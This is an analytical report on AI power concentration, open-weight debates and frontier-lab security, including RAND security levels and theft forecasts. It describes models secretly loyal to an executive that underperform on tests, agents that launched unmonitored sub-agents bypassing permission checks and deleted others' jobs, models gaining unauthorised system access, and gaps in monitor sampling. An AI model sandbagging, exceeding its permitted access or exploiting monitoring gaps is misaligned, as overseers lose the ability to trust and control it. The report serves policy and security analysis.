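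1. A chief executive with exclusive access tells the company's AI researchers to build the loyalty into the next model.
2. That model helps to train its successors and passes the loyalty on.
3. The successors do badly on tests whenever the executive wants to hide their abilities.
4. Governments and armed forces adopt systems descended from them, which the executive can later order to stage a coup.

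A foreign spy could also plant a loyalty in a model, but Davidson and colleagues consider the laboratory's own leaders the greatest danger because they have so much power over how the company builds its models.

Researchers have already trained models that conceal their goals until they can act on them. In 2025, such deception was basic and easy to detect, and it took so much technical work that colleagues would probably have noticed, but automation could replace those colleagues. Detection methods should improve too, but auditors may fall behind if the laboratory has much better AI than they do. Their success also depends on how much access they have. Davidson and colleagues cite an experiment by Marks and others in which auditing teams with access to a model's training data found its hidden objective, while a team that could only question the model did not.

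Hadshar points out that people planning to seize power with AI may hesitate if they suspect the system is misaligned, because it might turn on them. She adds that power may also remain spread out because competition keeps putting better models into customers' hands, or because automated research gives the leader only a small advantage. Voters, journalists and current officeholders will also resist if they can tell what is happening, so secrecy weakens this defence more than the others. She considers extreme concentration far from guaranteed but likely enough to be very concerning.

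### The case for publishing the weights

On 24 July 2026, a coalition that Fortune (2026) described as led by Nvidia and Microsoft published a letter defending open-weight models. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) traces the letter to the release of Kimi K3, which approached the performance of the best American models at a fraction of the cost. The Trump administration was considering action against open models, including sanctions on Chinese laboratories. More than 70 companies signed within days, and Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, put the number at 235 by 2 August. OpenAI was among the later signatories.

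*Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter from Microsoft and other companies, argues that closed models are not automatically safe. Thieves can breach them, customers can misuse them, and they can fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect. If a country depends on a few such models, each becomes a single point of failure, and a few providers control a critical technology. Open weights let many researchers look for flaws and develop safeguards, and let customers keep control of their data and avoid dependence on one supplier. The letter compares open weights with open-source software, which supports most of the internet and which the American military also uses.

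They concede that a developer loses control of a model once it publishes the weights, and that modified versions are hard to trace. They would respond with protections against demonstrated harms rather than a ban on publication.

A break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, supports part of their case. After OpenAI's agents hacked into its servers, Hugging Face wanted to investigate with advanced AI. According to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, the safeguards on closed models mistook the investigation for an attack and blocked it, so the company used open-weight models. The developer antirez draws another lesson from the break-in. He expects the first serious AI accident to happen inside a frontier laboratory, while employees or the few outsiders with access are testing a new model. Keeping the weights secret would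 not prevent that. The break-in is weaker evidence for publishing the best models, because laboratories could give verified defenders a less restricted version without releasing it to everyone.

Ben Brooks made a broader argument a year earlier in AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025). He saw companies making a habit of publishing only models that lagged behind their best. OpenAI, for example, released the open model GPT-OSS two days before its stronger closed model GPT-5. If frontier AI becomes essential to most work, he argues, businesses and public agencies will have to rent it from a handful of firms, an arrangement he calls "digital feudalism". They could not inspect it properly or adapt it freely, and they would have to trust the provider's promises about privacy. By contrast, a hospital that runs an open model on its own machines doesn't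 have to send patient data to the developer.

Konwinski (2026) raises a similar concern about research in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*. He writes that there is no open research ecosystem if the best scientists can reach the frontier only by joining a few secretive laboratories.

Brooks wants governments to permit powerful open models by default and restrict one only if it poses an unacceptable risk that cheaper measures cannot reduce. Regulators would also have to weigh the benefits and show that they had reasonable confidence in their estimates of harm. He does not want companies to publish everything, and he would accept outside testing before release. He admits that closed access measurably lowers some risks but points out that other barriers remain. Banks can block payments, software companies can repair flaws, and suppliers can control the ingredients of dangerous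 weapons.

Some of his evidence is dated. He wrote in 2025 that even the best models gave bad actors only negligible advantages. Anthropic has since reported that people used its model Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development, and it banned their accounts. CBS News notes that Anthropic could detect the activity partly because Claude runs on a closed system it oversees. Anthropic's report does not show how much Claude helped, but it makes the risk harder to dismiss as speculation.

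### Anthropic's answer

Anthropic did not sign the letter. PPC Land (2026) reports that some observers accused the company of favouring a ban on open-weight models to protect its business. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied in a post on 27 July that the company had never advocated such a ban. He called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good, and agreed that they widen access, give customers more control and strengthen competition in at least some uses.

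He disagreed that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop, or that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. His main example is biology, where a sufficiently capable model might help someone quickly make a pandemic weapon from widely available materials. Defending against it would take years even in the best case, which he illustrates with Operation Warp Speed, the American programme for Covid-19 vaccines. An attacker needs to succeed only once, but defenders have to develop, manufacture and distribute a treatment.

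Amodei therefore wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, so that judgments about which ones are too dangerous are based on evidence. He also wants tighter controls on chips for China and action against industrial-scale distillation. The companies' letter allows for action against unlawful distillation but warns against sweeping restrictions on distillation in general, because it is a common technique.

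Amodei's greatest concern is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the United States. He writes that the most dangerous model may be one that China trains in secret and gives only to its army and security services. Davidson and colleagues fear that leaders in democracies could do much the same. The tests Amodei proposes would do little to prevent this because they would take place before a model's release, so a company that never released its best model might not have to test it. Passing a safety test also would not show who was using the model or for what.

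Both camps have money at stake. Artzi, in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, attributes OpenAI and Anthropic's opposition to the threat open models pose to their valuations, although OpenAI has since signed the letter. The State of AI notes that Nvidia would sell more chips if thousands of companies ran their own models. These interests are a reason to check each side's claims, especially about who gains from wider access, but they do not show which side is right.

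### What theft and publication would spread

Even if secrecy concentrates power, model theft doesn't spread it to the public, because only the thief gets the model. Davidson and colleagues list theft among the reasons more groups may come to have frontier AI, though they think the pressures towards fewer groups are stronger. A stolen copy may limit what the leading country can do abroad, but it gives citizens no new way to check their own leaders. In the thief's country, a few officials may gain exclusive access. If the laboratory discovers the theft, it has a good reason to restrict access further.

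Publishing a model's weights gives the public access to it, but a company can publish an older model and keep using its best one in secret. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* puts the gap between open and closed models at about six months, and calls it somewhat reassuring because it limits the threat of a takeover by an open model. The gap also limits how well open models can check whoever controls the best closed ones. A model a few months old is still a useful counterweight if progress stays steady, but it may be almost useless if research speeds up as much as Davidson thinks possible.

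Publishing a model's weights lets researchers study it directly, but the developer can still withhold the training data and code, where a secret loyalty may be easier to find.

Amodei's point about biology is the strongest reason to keep some models closed. Where attack is much easier than defence, publishing a model may help attackers long before defenders can respond. Safeguards built into an open model would not prevent this, because users can remove them. CBS News found more than 8,000 models on Hugging Face under a search term for versions that no longer refuse requests. Hadshar accepts that concentration could reduce this kind of misuse, and that a sole developer would feel less pressure to neglect safety. But she argues that regulation and better technical safeguards could also reduce these risks, and that a struggle to become the sole developer might make powerful people take greater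 gambles.

Giving more people access to a dangerous AI model raises the risk of misuse, but the risk of a coup is greatest when only one person or group has access. Davidson and colleagues therefore recommend sharing dangerous capabilities with several accountable parties, which would differ by capability. People who defend critical systems would get hacking tools first. Employees and auditors would share the ability to do AI research, so that nobody could build a hidden loyalty into a model without the others being able to detect it. The public would usually get access to strategic advice. Few people would be able to use AI for military research, but several government bodies would oversee it.

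This middle course addresses Amodei's worry about biology better than publication does and spreads control more widely than secrecy does. It would not fully satisfy Brooks, because ordinary businesses would still have to rent the best models.

### Security that binds the people in charge

A laboratory can hide a model from outsiders without controlling the people who run it. For example, an isolated network can keep the weights from leaving while a chief executive uses the model inside it without supervision. A laboratory can also restrain its executives and still tell outsiders a good deal about what its models can do. The table compares how common protections affect outsiders and insiders.

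| Measure | Effect on thieves | Effect on the people in charge |
|---|---|---|
| Isolating the weights and limiting how fast data can leave | Makes copying much harder | Little, since they can use the model where it is |
| Cutting the number of people with access | Leaves fewer people to bribe or plant | May free them, because fewer colleagues can object |
| Concealing what internal models can do | Hides what is worth stealing | Frees them, because outsiders know less |
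| Logging every use, with independent review | Exposes suspicious activity | Exposes misuse, if they cannot alter the logs |
| Requiring permission from several people | Stops one bribed employee from acting alone | Stops one executive from acting alone, if the others can safely refuse |
| Dividing the work between teams and reviewing all code | Makes sabotage harder | Makes it harder to plant a secret loyalty |
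| Storing fingerprints of the weights in several places | Reveals tampering but not copying | Reveals later changes, but not a loyalty planted during training |
| Auditing models for secret loyalties | May uncover sabotage but does not prevent copying | May uncover a loyalty, if auditors have enough access |

A model's fingerprint is a short code calculated from its weights, and it changes if anyone alters them. Davidson and colleagues want a designated team to test all the protections together by trying to gain access to an unguarded model and to plant a loyalty. Hadshar thinks audits and internal security are among the more achievable ways to limit the concentration of power.

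The measures that restrain executives have weaknesses. Two people can conspire to approve each other's code. Researchers routinely retrain models, and any retraining could remove safeguards or make a model loyal to a particular person or group. This makes it hard to tell abuse from research. Reviews and approvals slow people down. Detailed logs could become evidence against the company in court, which gives it a reason not to keep them.

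Adding auditors gives a spy more people to recruit, which matters if the RAND experts who wanted to limit access to the low tens of people are right. Auditors don't need to receive the file, since they can question a model through a monitored connection. But a thorough audit also requires the training data and code, which contain many of the algorithmic insights a spy would want. Davidson and colleagues raise the possibility that auditors could question an AI system that can read this material but cannot leak it.

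A determined leader could also try to abolish the checks. Davidson and colleagues reply that one person cannot remove government oversight or technically enforced contract conditions. Internal rules are weaker, but they are harder to abolish if they are well established and barely slow the work. This is a reason to introduce them early, while a company still depends on many employees and ignoring their objections would harm it.

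## How laboratory security is graded, required and checked

Colleagues, auditors and officials can restrain a laboratory's leaders or check its protection against theft only if they can see what happens inside it. A government deciding whether to rely on models being secure or plan for their loss needs to know how secure they are. Most of what the public knows about that security comes from the companies or from people who have not seen their systems.

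### The December 2026 assessments

On 4 December 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below SL3 on RAND's scale, citing two unnamed people familiar with the matter. If the rating is right, both companies are at least one level short of stopping the standard operations of leading state-sponsored groups, and at least two levels short of stopping a top-priority operation.

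Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, quotes Brianna Rosen, the former White House official who has studied both companies' security, as saying that SL3 is "well below what you need" against a country as capable as China, and that she and others had warned about this for years. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, said the laboratories' spending on cybersecurity doesn't match what they say about the risks of AI. She thinks they could do much more and should be required to.

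Rosen now leads research at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. According to udn's *FT：Anthropic、OpenAI系統安全防禦不足 遭大陸駭客入侵風險高*, she also argues that the companies need more help from the federal government, which has security expertise and classified assessments of the threat. Without those assessments, a laboratory and anyone grading it from outside have to guess which attacks it should prepare for.

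Some retellings overstated the story. The summary at the top of *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) puts both companies below SL3, although the newspaper's sources said the companies might have reached that level. newmoney's *Financial Times* makes the more important point that the rating is an estimate of how well the companies could resist an attack, and that nobody has found that a theft took place.

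Faisal reports that Anthropic disputed the description of the assessments, saying RAND had made them without access to the company's internal systems. According to Newsit's *OpenAI και Anthropic*, Anthropic accepted that it must invest more to withstand advanced state attacks. OpenAI said that security was among its main priorities and that it had several layers of protection, some of which use AI. Neither company claims a higher security level in these accounts.

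RAND's lack of access could have made its rating too low or too high, because an outsider may not know about a good defence that the company keeps quiet, or about a forgotten account that gives a contractor too many rights. But the lack of access makes little difference to the conclusion about state attackers, because Anthropic had already reached the same conclusion about itself.

### What Anthropic concedes

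Anthropic's second Risk Report, published on 14 August 2026, covers the company's models and safeguards up to mid-July. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) summarises the report's appendix on weight security. Anthropic designed its protection to stop cybercriminals, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies. It does not claim to stop sophisticated insiders, or states that combine several previously unknown software flaws in one attack, and says no frontier developer can yet stop them.

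Anthropic calls this standard ASL-3, short for AI Safety Level 3. RAND's similarly named SL3 includes insiders among the attackers a laboratory should stop, while ASL-3 excludes sophisticated insiders. A laboratory that met only ASL-3 would therefore fall somewhat short of SL3. This is consistent with the rating in the Financial Times, regardless of how much RAND's assessors could see.

The appendix lists ten controls. Two people must approve access to the weights, only approved programs can run, and privileged cloud users must prove their identity again every hour. Anthropic also limits how fast data can leave its systems. RAND asks for hardware limits of this kind only at SL4, so Anthropic may be ahead of SL3 in one respect and behind it in another. A more exact comparison is hard because Anthropic attached caveats to six of the controls, then removed those caveats from the public version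 without saying which six had them. The caveats would presumably help an attacker, but without them readers can't tell how well the defences work.

Anthropic expects security to get harder for three reasons. It keeps adding computing capacity from different suppliers, some with less mature security than others. AI models are improving faster than defences, which makes capable attackers more dangerous. Stricter customer checks and measures against distillation also make it harder for thieves to get what they want by other means, so stealing the weights becomes relatively more attractive.

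These defences protect at least one model that the public cannot use. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic's staff make heavy use of Model 2, an unreleased system, for coding and generating data. The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that it would be extremely bad if someone stole it. Anthropic tested how often its models could find the cause of research problems that the company had already solved, leaving out those that an earlier model handled reliably. Model 2 scored 62.8 per cent and Mythos 5, its predecessor in heavy internal use, scored 50.3 per cent. Anthropic thinks a model that could replace its research staff would score about 85 per cent. Model 2 is the kind of unreleased system that Delaney and Acharya argued should be protected first.

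A model with restricted access can have the same weights as a public one. ai.rud.is points out that Fable 5, which Anthropic sells to the public with broader filters, has the same weights as Mythos 5, which only invited customers can use. A thief who copied the weights from the servers that run Fable 5 would therefore also have the weights of Mythos 5.

### What the other companies have disclosed

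Before Anthropic rewrote its policy in 2026, the blog ailabwatch compared the published policies of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic and found OpenAI's the hardest to interpret. OpenAI described a "High" security standard without specifying which attackers it should stop, and left a stricter "Critical" standard for later. According to the blog, the listed measures sounded like SL2 or slightly better. If the Financial Times is right, OpenAI's actual protection is better than that, so a written policy can understate a laboratory's security as well as overstate it.

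Google DeepMind used RAND's scale, so its intentions were clearer. It recommended protection from SL2 to SL4, depending on a model's capabilities. SL4 was for models that could do AI research largely without people, and SL3 was for slightly less capable models. These were only recommendations, and Google's own adoption of them depended partly on whether other companies adopted them too. The policy showed what level Google thought a future model should have, but gave outsiders no way to find out what level its existing models had.

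Meta and xAI have set looser goals. In its 2025 Frontier AI Framework, Meta promised to protect its most dangerous models against theft as far as was technically feasible and commercially practicable. In its own 2025 framework, xAI aimed to stop motivated thieves without state backing, which is close to what Anthropic claims for ASL-3. The Financial Times ratings did not cover Meta, xAI or Google.

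According to ailabwatch, the companies' security is opaque, and a laboratory cannot simply show what level it has reached. A company that was doing better would therefore find it difficult to prove, and its competitors would have reason to suspect it of cutting corners even if it wasn't.

### Five ways of finding out

Outsiders can learn about a laboratory's security in five ways, and each leaves something out.

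| Method | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| The company's own account | Which attackers the company tries to stop, and weaknesses it admits | Weaknesses it has missed or withheld |
| Outside grading without access | Whether its known practices fit a given level | How its controls work from day to day |
| Audit with access | Whether the controls exist and the records support the company's claims | Flaws that nobody thought to look for, or that appear later |
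| Simulated attack | That a particular way in works | That no other way in works, or that a larger attacker would fail |
| Known incidents | That somebody got through, or that a control failed | How many cases nobody noticed or disclosed |

Anthropic's concession about states is good evidence because it is embarrassing and the company gains nothing by understating its security. Its reassuring statements deserve less weight, partly because it has an interest in making them and partly because it can be wrong about its own safeguards without meaning to mislead, as it was from May 2025 until April 2026. During that time, it processed conversations with its data-labelling contractors without the filters that block dangerous questions about biology. About 50,000 people took part in roughly 133 million exchanges. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the record of what they would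 have caught. Anthropic published a Risk Report in February 2026 without knowing this, and in August it raised one of that report's ratings from "very low" to "low".

Although this failure did not involve the weights, the appendix on weight security also relies on what the company knows about its own controls. GovAI welcomed the Risk Reports for making Anthropic more open, but noted that they still rely largely on self-reporting.

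An auditor with access can test such claims. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed a section of the February report in which Anthropic argued that the danger from automated research and development was very low. Anthropic gave the reviewers unpublished material. They found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, and criticised the rigour of the argument. This review, too, was about a subject other than security, but it shows that an outside body can see confidential material and then disagree with the company in public.

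Weight security has not yet received the same treatment in public. Since April 2026, Anthropic's policy has allowed its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects members of the company's board, to request an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve the reviewer. The trust did not request one for the August report, thezvi notes. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, called in December for independent evaluators to have access to developers' internal systems, Daily Sabah reports. Such access would address the company's objection to RAND's assessments.

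Simulated attacks give more direct evidence, because the tester tries to get through the defences instead of trusting a description of them. In February and March 2026, a METR staff member spent three weeks trying to defeat the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. The tester found several new weaknesses, and Anthropic has repaired some of them. Anthropic said none was as severe as those it already knew about. thezvi at first found this reassuring, then realised it meant that Anthropic already knew of worse weaknesses.

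Three weeks of one person's work is also very little compared with the labour a state can use. By RAND's definition, an OC4 operation may employ 100 people for a year, more than 1,700 times as much. The comparison is crude, because a tester with the company's cooperation can skip much of what a spy has to do. Still, a state can probably find a hole if a small test does, but a test that finds nothing is little evidence of what a state could do.

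### Why an absence of known thefts is weak evidence

No frontier laboratory has publicly confirmed that a state stole its best model. How Anthropic learned of other failures helps us judge whether this lack of confirmation is good evidence that no such theft has happened.

In April 2026, an outside tip alerted Anthropic that contractors at its data-labelling suppliers had exploited a flaw to obtain a key to its models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the route stayed open for several weeks and gave access to Mythos Preview for about two of them. Nobody took any weights. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of the tip, but it had not discovered the access itself.

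In another case, an employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a group of computers that held very sensitive resources. Old instructions caused the agent to start further agents that skipped the usual permission checks, and Anthropic's monitoring covered none of them. Anthropic noticed only when one of the agents deleted many of other people's jobs. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this.

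Anthropic made a third discovery when it reviewed 141,006 past test runs. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents, after a mistake in an outside company's test environment left the models connected to the internet. According to thezvi, Anthropic began the review only after similar trouble at OpenAI.

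Anthropic learned of these failures from a tip, from visible damage and from a scandal involving someone else. A thief who copies the weights may cause no damage, and a spy's employer will not send a tip. These cases show that Anthropic's monitoring has gaps and that the company can be unaware of them for a long time. They do not show that it would miss a theft of the weights, because it presumably watches access to them much more closely than a contractor's tools or a test environment.

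Some of those gaps are deliberate, because checking everything would cost too much. One of Anthropic's monitors samples only 0.2 per cent of certain internal traffic in which AI systems use tools. If an agent made 100 such requests and the monitor sampled each independently, the chance of it checking at least one would be about 18 per cent. Other traffic gets much more attention, and staff review around 50 suspicious cases by hand each week. A second filter keeps that number low by cutting false alarms by a factor of about 185, but thezvi notes that in two cases it also discarded most of the real problems.

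A simple calculation shows how much can be inferred from silence. Let *p* be the chance that somebody stole a laboratory's weights during a year, and *d* the chance that such a theft would have become public by now. If no theft has become public, the chance that one took place is:

*p*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *pd*)

Suppose *p* is 30 per cent. If only one theft in ten becomes public, a year of silence reduces the chance to about 28 per cent, so the silence is very weak evidence. If eight in ten become public, it drops to about 8 per cent. These figures are invented, but the first case is probably closer to the truth for thefts by states. The intelligence service has strong reasons to keep quiet, and the company may not know about the theft or may not want its customers to know. RAND's experts also knew of many such attacks that had stayed secret.

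The lack of reported thefts is better evidence about attackers who want to be noticed. A criminal gang would probably demand a ransom or try to sell the model, and an activist would publish it. Neither has happened to a leading closed model recently, so such attackers have probably not succeeded, as one would expect of companies near SL3.

### Anthropic's commitments, from ASL-3 to the 2026 rewrite

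Anthropic has published more about its security than its competitors have, so readers can trace how its promises changed. In an early post on security, Anthropic wrote that frontier models needed far more protection than is standard for other commercial technologies. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, required stronger protection for models that passed certain capability thresholds.

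In October 2024, Anthropic set out what it called non-binding plans for ASL-3, which are included in the policy's change log (Anthropic, 2026). Nobody would have permanent access to the weights. Employees would get temporary access with a colleague's approval, and most researchers would use tools that did not touch the weights directly. The company would plant fake weights to expose intruders and search its offices for listening devices. It would also hire outside experts to simulate attacks, including attacks by insiders.

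On 14 May 2025, Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard by changing a footnote. The standard had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", but now excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised insiders. Anthropic called this a minor revision. Later that month it released Claude Opus 4, its first model under ASL-3.

ailabwatch suspects that Anthropic added the exception because it had to meet the standard and could not meet the old version. The timing fits, but it does not prove the motive. In the report that accompanied the release, Anthropic wrote that it had not determined whether Opus 4 needed ASL-3 and was applying the standard as a precaution. It also admitted that the first version would almost certainly not be perfect.

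The exception may be wider than it sounds. It covers people who have lasting access to systems that process the weights, or who can request temporary access. ailabwatch thinks this includes many employees, and notes that an outsider who takes over an employee's account gains that employee's access, so a laboratory vulnerable to many insiders is also vulnerable to many outsiders. Critics have also asked whether the exception extends to people at the cloud companies whose machines run Anthropic's models, which would mean it covers many more people.

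Anthropic had promised that a future ASL-4 standard would protect the weights against states, but had not yet specified how. In the February 2026 rewrite, it replaced this promise with the SL4 recommendation for the whole industry. According to thezvi, under the recommendations companies should ensure that theft of the weights does not significantly raise the risk of catastrophe, even if malicious insiders have a high level of access. Anthropic's own standard does not cover those insiders.

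Anthropic replaced the old promise with goals to meet before its models greatly accelerate AI research. One is to pursue ambitious research projects on security against the best-resourced attackers. Another is to record all critical AI development inside the company and have AI systems search the records for suspicious behaviour by people or AI systems. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that it had launched the research projects and would replace that goal with more detailed ones. Outsiders can easily check whether a project has been launched, but launching it does not yet protect anything.

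GovAI thinks being honest about such limits is better than keeping commitments that a company won't follow, but it worries that competitors will use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own. thezvi is more sceptical about such commitments. He expects a laboratory to adjust its threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and to act with care if a model is obviously dangerous but technically below the threshold. On that view, a company's promises matter less than what its leaders believe when they have to decide.

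In their older policies, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic also each reserved the right to accept weaker safeguards if a competitor went ahead without equivalent ones. OpenAI set the strictest conditions. It would first have to rigorously confirm what the competitor had done, announce the change and remain more protective than the competitor. These conditions would be hard to meet honestly for weight security, because no company can inspect another's defences.

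### What governments require

Laws on frontier AI mostly require companies to have a security plan but let them decide how strong it should be. California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a framework that explains, among other things, how they protect unreleased model weights from unauthorised transfer by insiders or outsiders, but it sets no minimum level of security. The state's attorney general can seek penalties if a company breaks its own framework, so a company can limit its legal risk by promising little.

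SB 53 also requires companies to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office. A theft of weights counts as one only if it leads to death or injury. If a foreign government copied a model and quietly used it for research, this provision would not require the company to report the theft, even if it knew. The law will therefore add little to what is known about state espionage.

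New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, follows California's approach but sets a shorter deadline for reporting incidents. thezvi notes that Anthropic cites its support for California's SB 53 and an Illinois bill, SB 315, among the benefits of having a company like itself at the frontier.

The European Union's AI Act goes somewhat further. It requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to protect both the model and its physical infrastructure adequately. A voluntary Code of Practice sets out one way to comply. Companies that sign it must state which attackers their security is meant to stop, including at least insiders and outsiders without state backing. An exception as broad as Anthropic's may be hard to reconcile with that requirement. The EU's AI Office supervises compliance, but each company sets its own security goal.

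METR (2025) published a template to help companies write the framework that the Code requires. The template has sections on security measures and on how well the safeguards work. It mentions independent external assessors in connection with monitoring models after release, but such monitoring is of limited use against the theft of a model that the company has not released.

In September 2026, President Trump and six technology companies signed an accord at the White House. It provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. An auditor with real access could supply much of the missing evidence, but the accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it.

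Politicians can also ask companies directly. After Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into real systems, Representative Greg Casar led a demand for information on 10 August 2026, and Anthropic replied two weeks later. In a follow-up letter, Rep. Casar's office listed questions that the company had not fully answered, including which models and which period its review of 141,006 runs had covered, and whether it could now confirm that the three incidents were the only ones. The letters concerned the conduct of AI agents, but a letter about stolen weights would have the same limits. It could make gaps in a company's answers public but could not compel the company to fill them, and the company may not know the answers.

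In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) proposed a stronger arrangement in its Advanced AI Framework. Developers would test their models for certain catastrophic risks, show how they had reduced those risks, publish the results and answer to a government agency with the power to act. For weight security, such an agency would have two advantages over a private auditor. It could compare the defences with classified knowledge of what foreign intelligence services can do, and it could confirm a laboratory's security level to competitors without publishing the details. It would also have to protect what it learned, because its records of every frontier laboratory's weaknesses would be a target for theft.

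## How likely theft is: the forecasts and their record so far

A security grade roughly indicates which attackers a laboratory could stop, but not how likely a theft is by a particular date. Greenblatt thought China would probably steal the first models that outperform human experts, but he gave no year or percentage. The most detailed public forecast with dates and numbers is Romeo Dean's *Security Forecast* (2025), a supplement to *AI 2027*, which is a scenario of how AI might develop up to the end of 2027. Dean uses the invented companies OpenBrain and DeepCent to represent the leading American and Chinese developers. Some of his dates have passed, so readers can compare his numbers with events.

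### How Dean redefines the security levels

Dean keeps RAND's five classes of attacker but grades each company twice, once for its weights and once for its algorithmic insights, which he calls "secrets". The two grades may differ because a company can lock down its servers while its staff still discuss their best ideas in an insecure office.

He also defines the levels numerically. A company reaches level 3 for weights if it has a 95 per cent chance of stopping an OC3 attacker who tries to steal its best model in under two months. The other levels work the same way. For secrets, he takes the ten most useful kilobytes of information from the past month, and the company needs a 95 per cent chance of losing no more than one of them. A kilobyte is a paragraph of about 170 words.

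RAND's own definition requires that a system "can likely thwart" the matching attackers, with no percentage or time limit. Dean's version is stricter about probability but more lenient about time. If a laboratory slows its outgoing connections so much that a thief needs three months to copy a model, the laboratory passes Dean's test, even though the thief eventually gets the whole file. In his scenario, AI improves so quickly that the model loses much of its value during those three months, but it would lose less if progress were slower.

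A laboratory with a 95 per cent chance of stopping each attack would still have a 40 per cent chance of losing its weights within ten independent attacks.

### What he projected

The table gives Dean's figures for the leading American company. The last two columns show how many employees have access to a good part of the newest secrets and how many of those employees are leaking to China.

| Date | Weights level | Secrets level | Employees with access | Leaking |
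|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 2.2 | 1.5 | 1,000 | 5 |
| December 2025 | 2.7 | 2.0 | 1,500 | 10 |
| December 2026 | 3.3 | 2.4 | 2,000 | 20 |
| April 2027 | 3.8 | 3.3 | 300 | 3 |
| August 2027 | 4.3 | 3.9 | 200 | 1 |
| December 2027 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 100 | 0 |

Dean expected American companies to do little about security in 2025, because open-weight models were close behind and researchers worked faster with easy access to the weights. In 2026, he expected models to begin speeding up AI research noticeably, and a lead of about six months would be worth protecting. The companies would then restrict the fast connections out of their data centres, which he considered the main step towards security level 3. He expected a Chinese theft early in 2027, after which the American government would get involved and the leading company would move from level 3 to level 5 in about twelve months.

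He thought secrets would remain less secure than weights until late 2027, because so many employees could reproduce them from memory. He expected the secrets to become safer once AI systems did most of the research and the company could cut off most of its staff's access to them.

Dean expected China to overtake the United States in weight security, reaching 3.4 by December 2026. Dean also expected China to start merging its AI companies into one national project around the middle of 2026 and to protect the project against American sabotage.

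### Errors in the arithmetic

Dean writes that stealing secrets takes about a million times less bandwidth than stealing weights, and compares one kilobyte with two terabytes a month. The correct factor for those figures is two billion. The error doesn't weaken his argument, since secrets are even easier to steal than he says.

Some of his transfer rates for weights don't fit his own definition, which allows only two months for a theft. He assumes a model of 4 terabytes in December 2025 and 8 terabytes in December 2026, and lists the rates a thief would need as 1 and 2.5 terabytes a month. At those rates the thefts would take four months and just over three. To finish in two months, a thief would need rates of 2 and 4 terabytes a month. The figures for 2027 do fit the definition. For December 2024, one of his tables gives the model's size as 1 terabyte and another gives 2.

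These errors probably don't change the security levels, because Dean does not seem to have calculated the levels from the transfer rates. The levels are his judgement, and their decimals make them look more exact than they are. In his table, the American company reaches level 5 for secrets in December 2027, but in his text it does so in 2028, after another three to six months of work.

The assumed file size matters more. Four terabytes a month is about 1.5 megabytes per second, so a laboratory that kept unexplained outgoing traffic below that rate would meet the two-month standard for an 8-terabyte model. Kimi K3 is about a fifth of that size. If the best closed models are closer to Kimi K3's size, limits on outgoing data would have to be about five times tighter to give the same protection.

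### The polls behind the forecast

Dean based several of his estimates on anonymous polls of people at AI security workshops. In the larger poll, held in Berkeley in November 2024, 27 of 30 participants answered. Of those, 21 agreed that a state would most likely steal frontier weights from an American company before 2030, four were neutral and two disagreed. Seventeen thought no company would reach SL5 unless the law required or strongly encouraged it and the government helped. Only six thought that a government which made AI security its top defence priority, with a budget of more than $100 billion, could secure a whole frontier project to SL5 in under six months.

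The other poll was an online session in January 2025 with ten participants. Dean reports a response rate of 90 per cent, so there may have been only nine answers. The group gave these chances:

- 41.5 per cent that Stargate, OpenAI's planned giant data centre, or one of similar size would meet SL5 before 2028;
- 46.9 per cent that the American government would learn of a theft by a state in 2027 within a month;
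- 32.8 per cent that, if it found out China had stolen a model with strong hacking skills, it would urgently raise security to SL5 within six months.

The first result means that 78 per cent of those who answered thought theft more likely than not, though people often read it as a 78 per cent chance of theft. Someone who put the chance at 55 per cent and someone who put it at 95 would both have agreed. The sample is also small. Even if the 27 respondents were a random selection of security professionals, the share of all such professionals who agree could plausibly be anywhere from 59 to 89 per cent.

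The respondents were not a random sample, because people who attend an AI security workshop are more likely than others to think AI companies have a security problem. They probably also know more about it than most. The polls are useful evidence of what specialists believed in the winter of 2024–25, but they can't give a precise probability of theft.

Dean then adjusted the results. In his forecast Washington notices the theft, although the group thought it slightly more likely than not that Washington would fail to notice one within a month. The group gave a large data centre less than an even chance of reaching SL5 before 2028, but in his forecast the leading American project reaches it at about that time. He explains that AI improves faster in the scenario and that the government gets involved sooner. These adjustments are reasonable because a scenario has to choose one outcome at each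 step, but the people he polled did not expect the quick rise to SL5 in his table.

### How the forecast compares with 2026

Dean's forecast of 3.3 for December 2026 was close to, but slightly above, the grade the Financial Times reported for OpenAI and Anthropic, which was SL3 or just below. In a second version of his table, Dean rounds his forecasts down to whole levels, which puts the leading company at 3.

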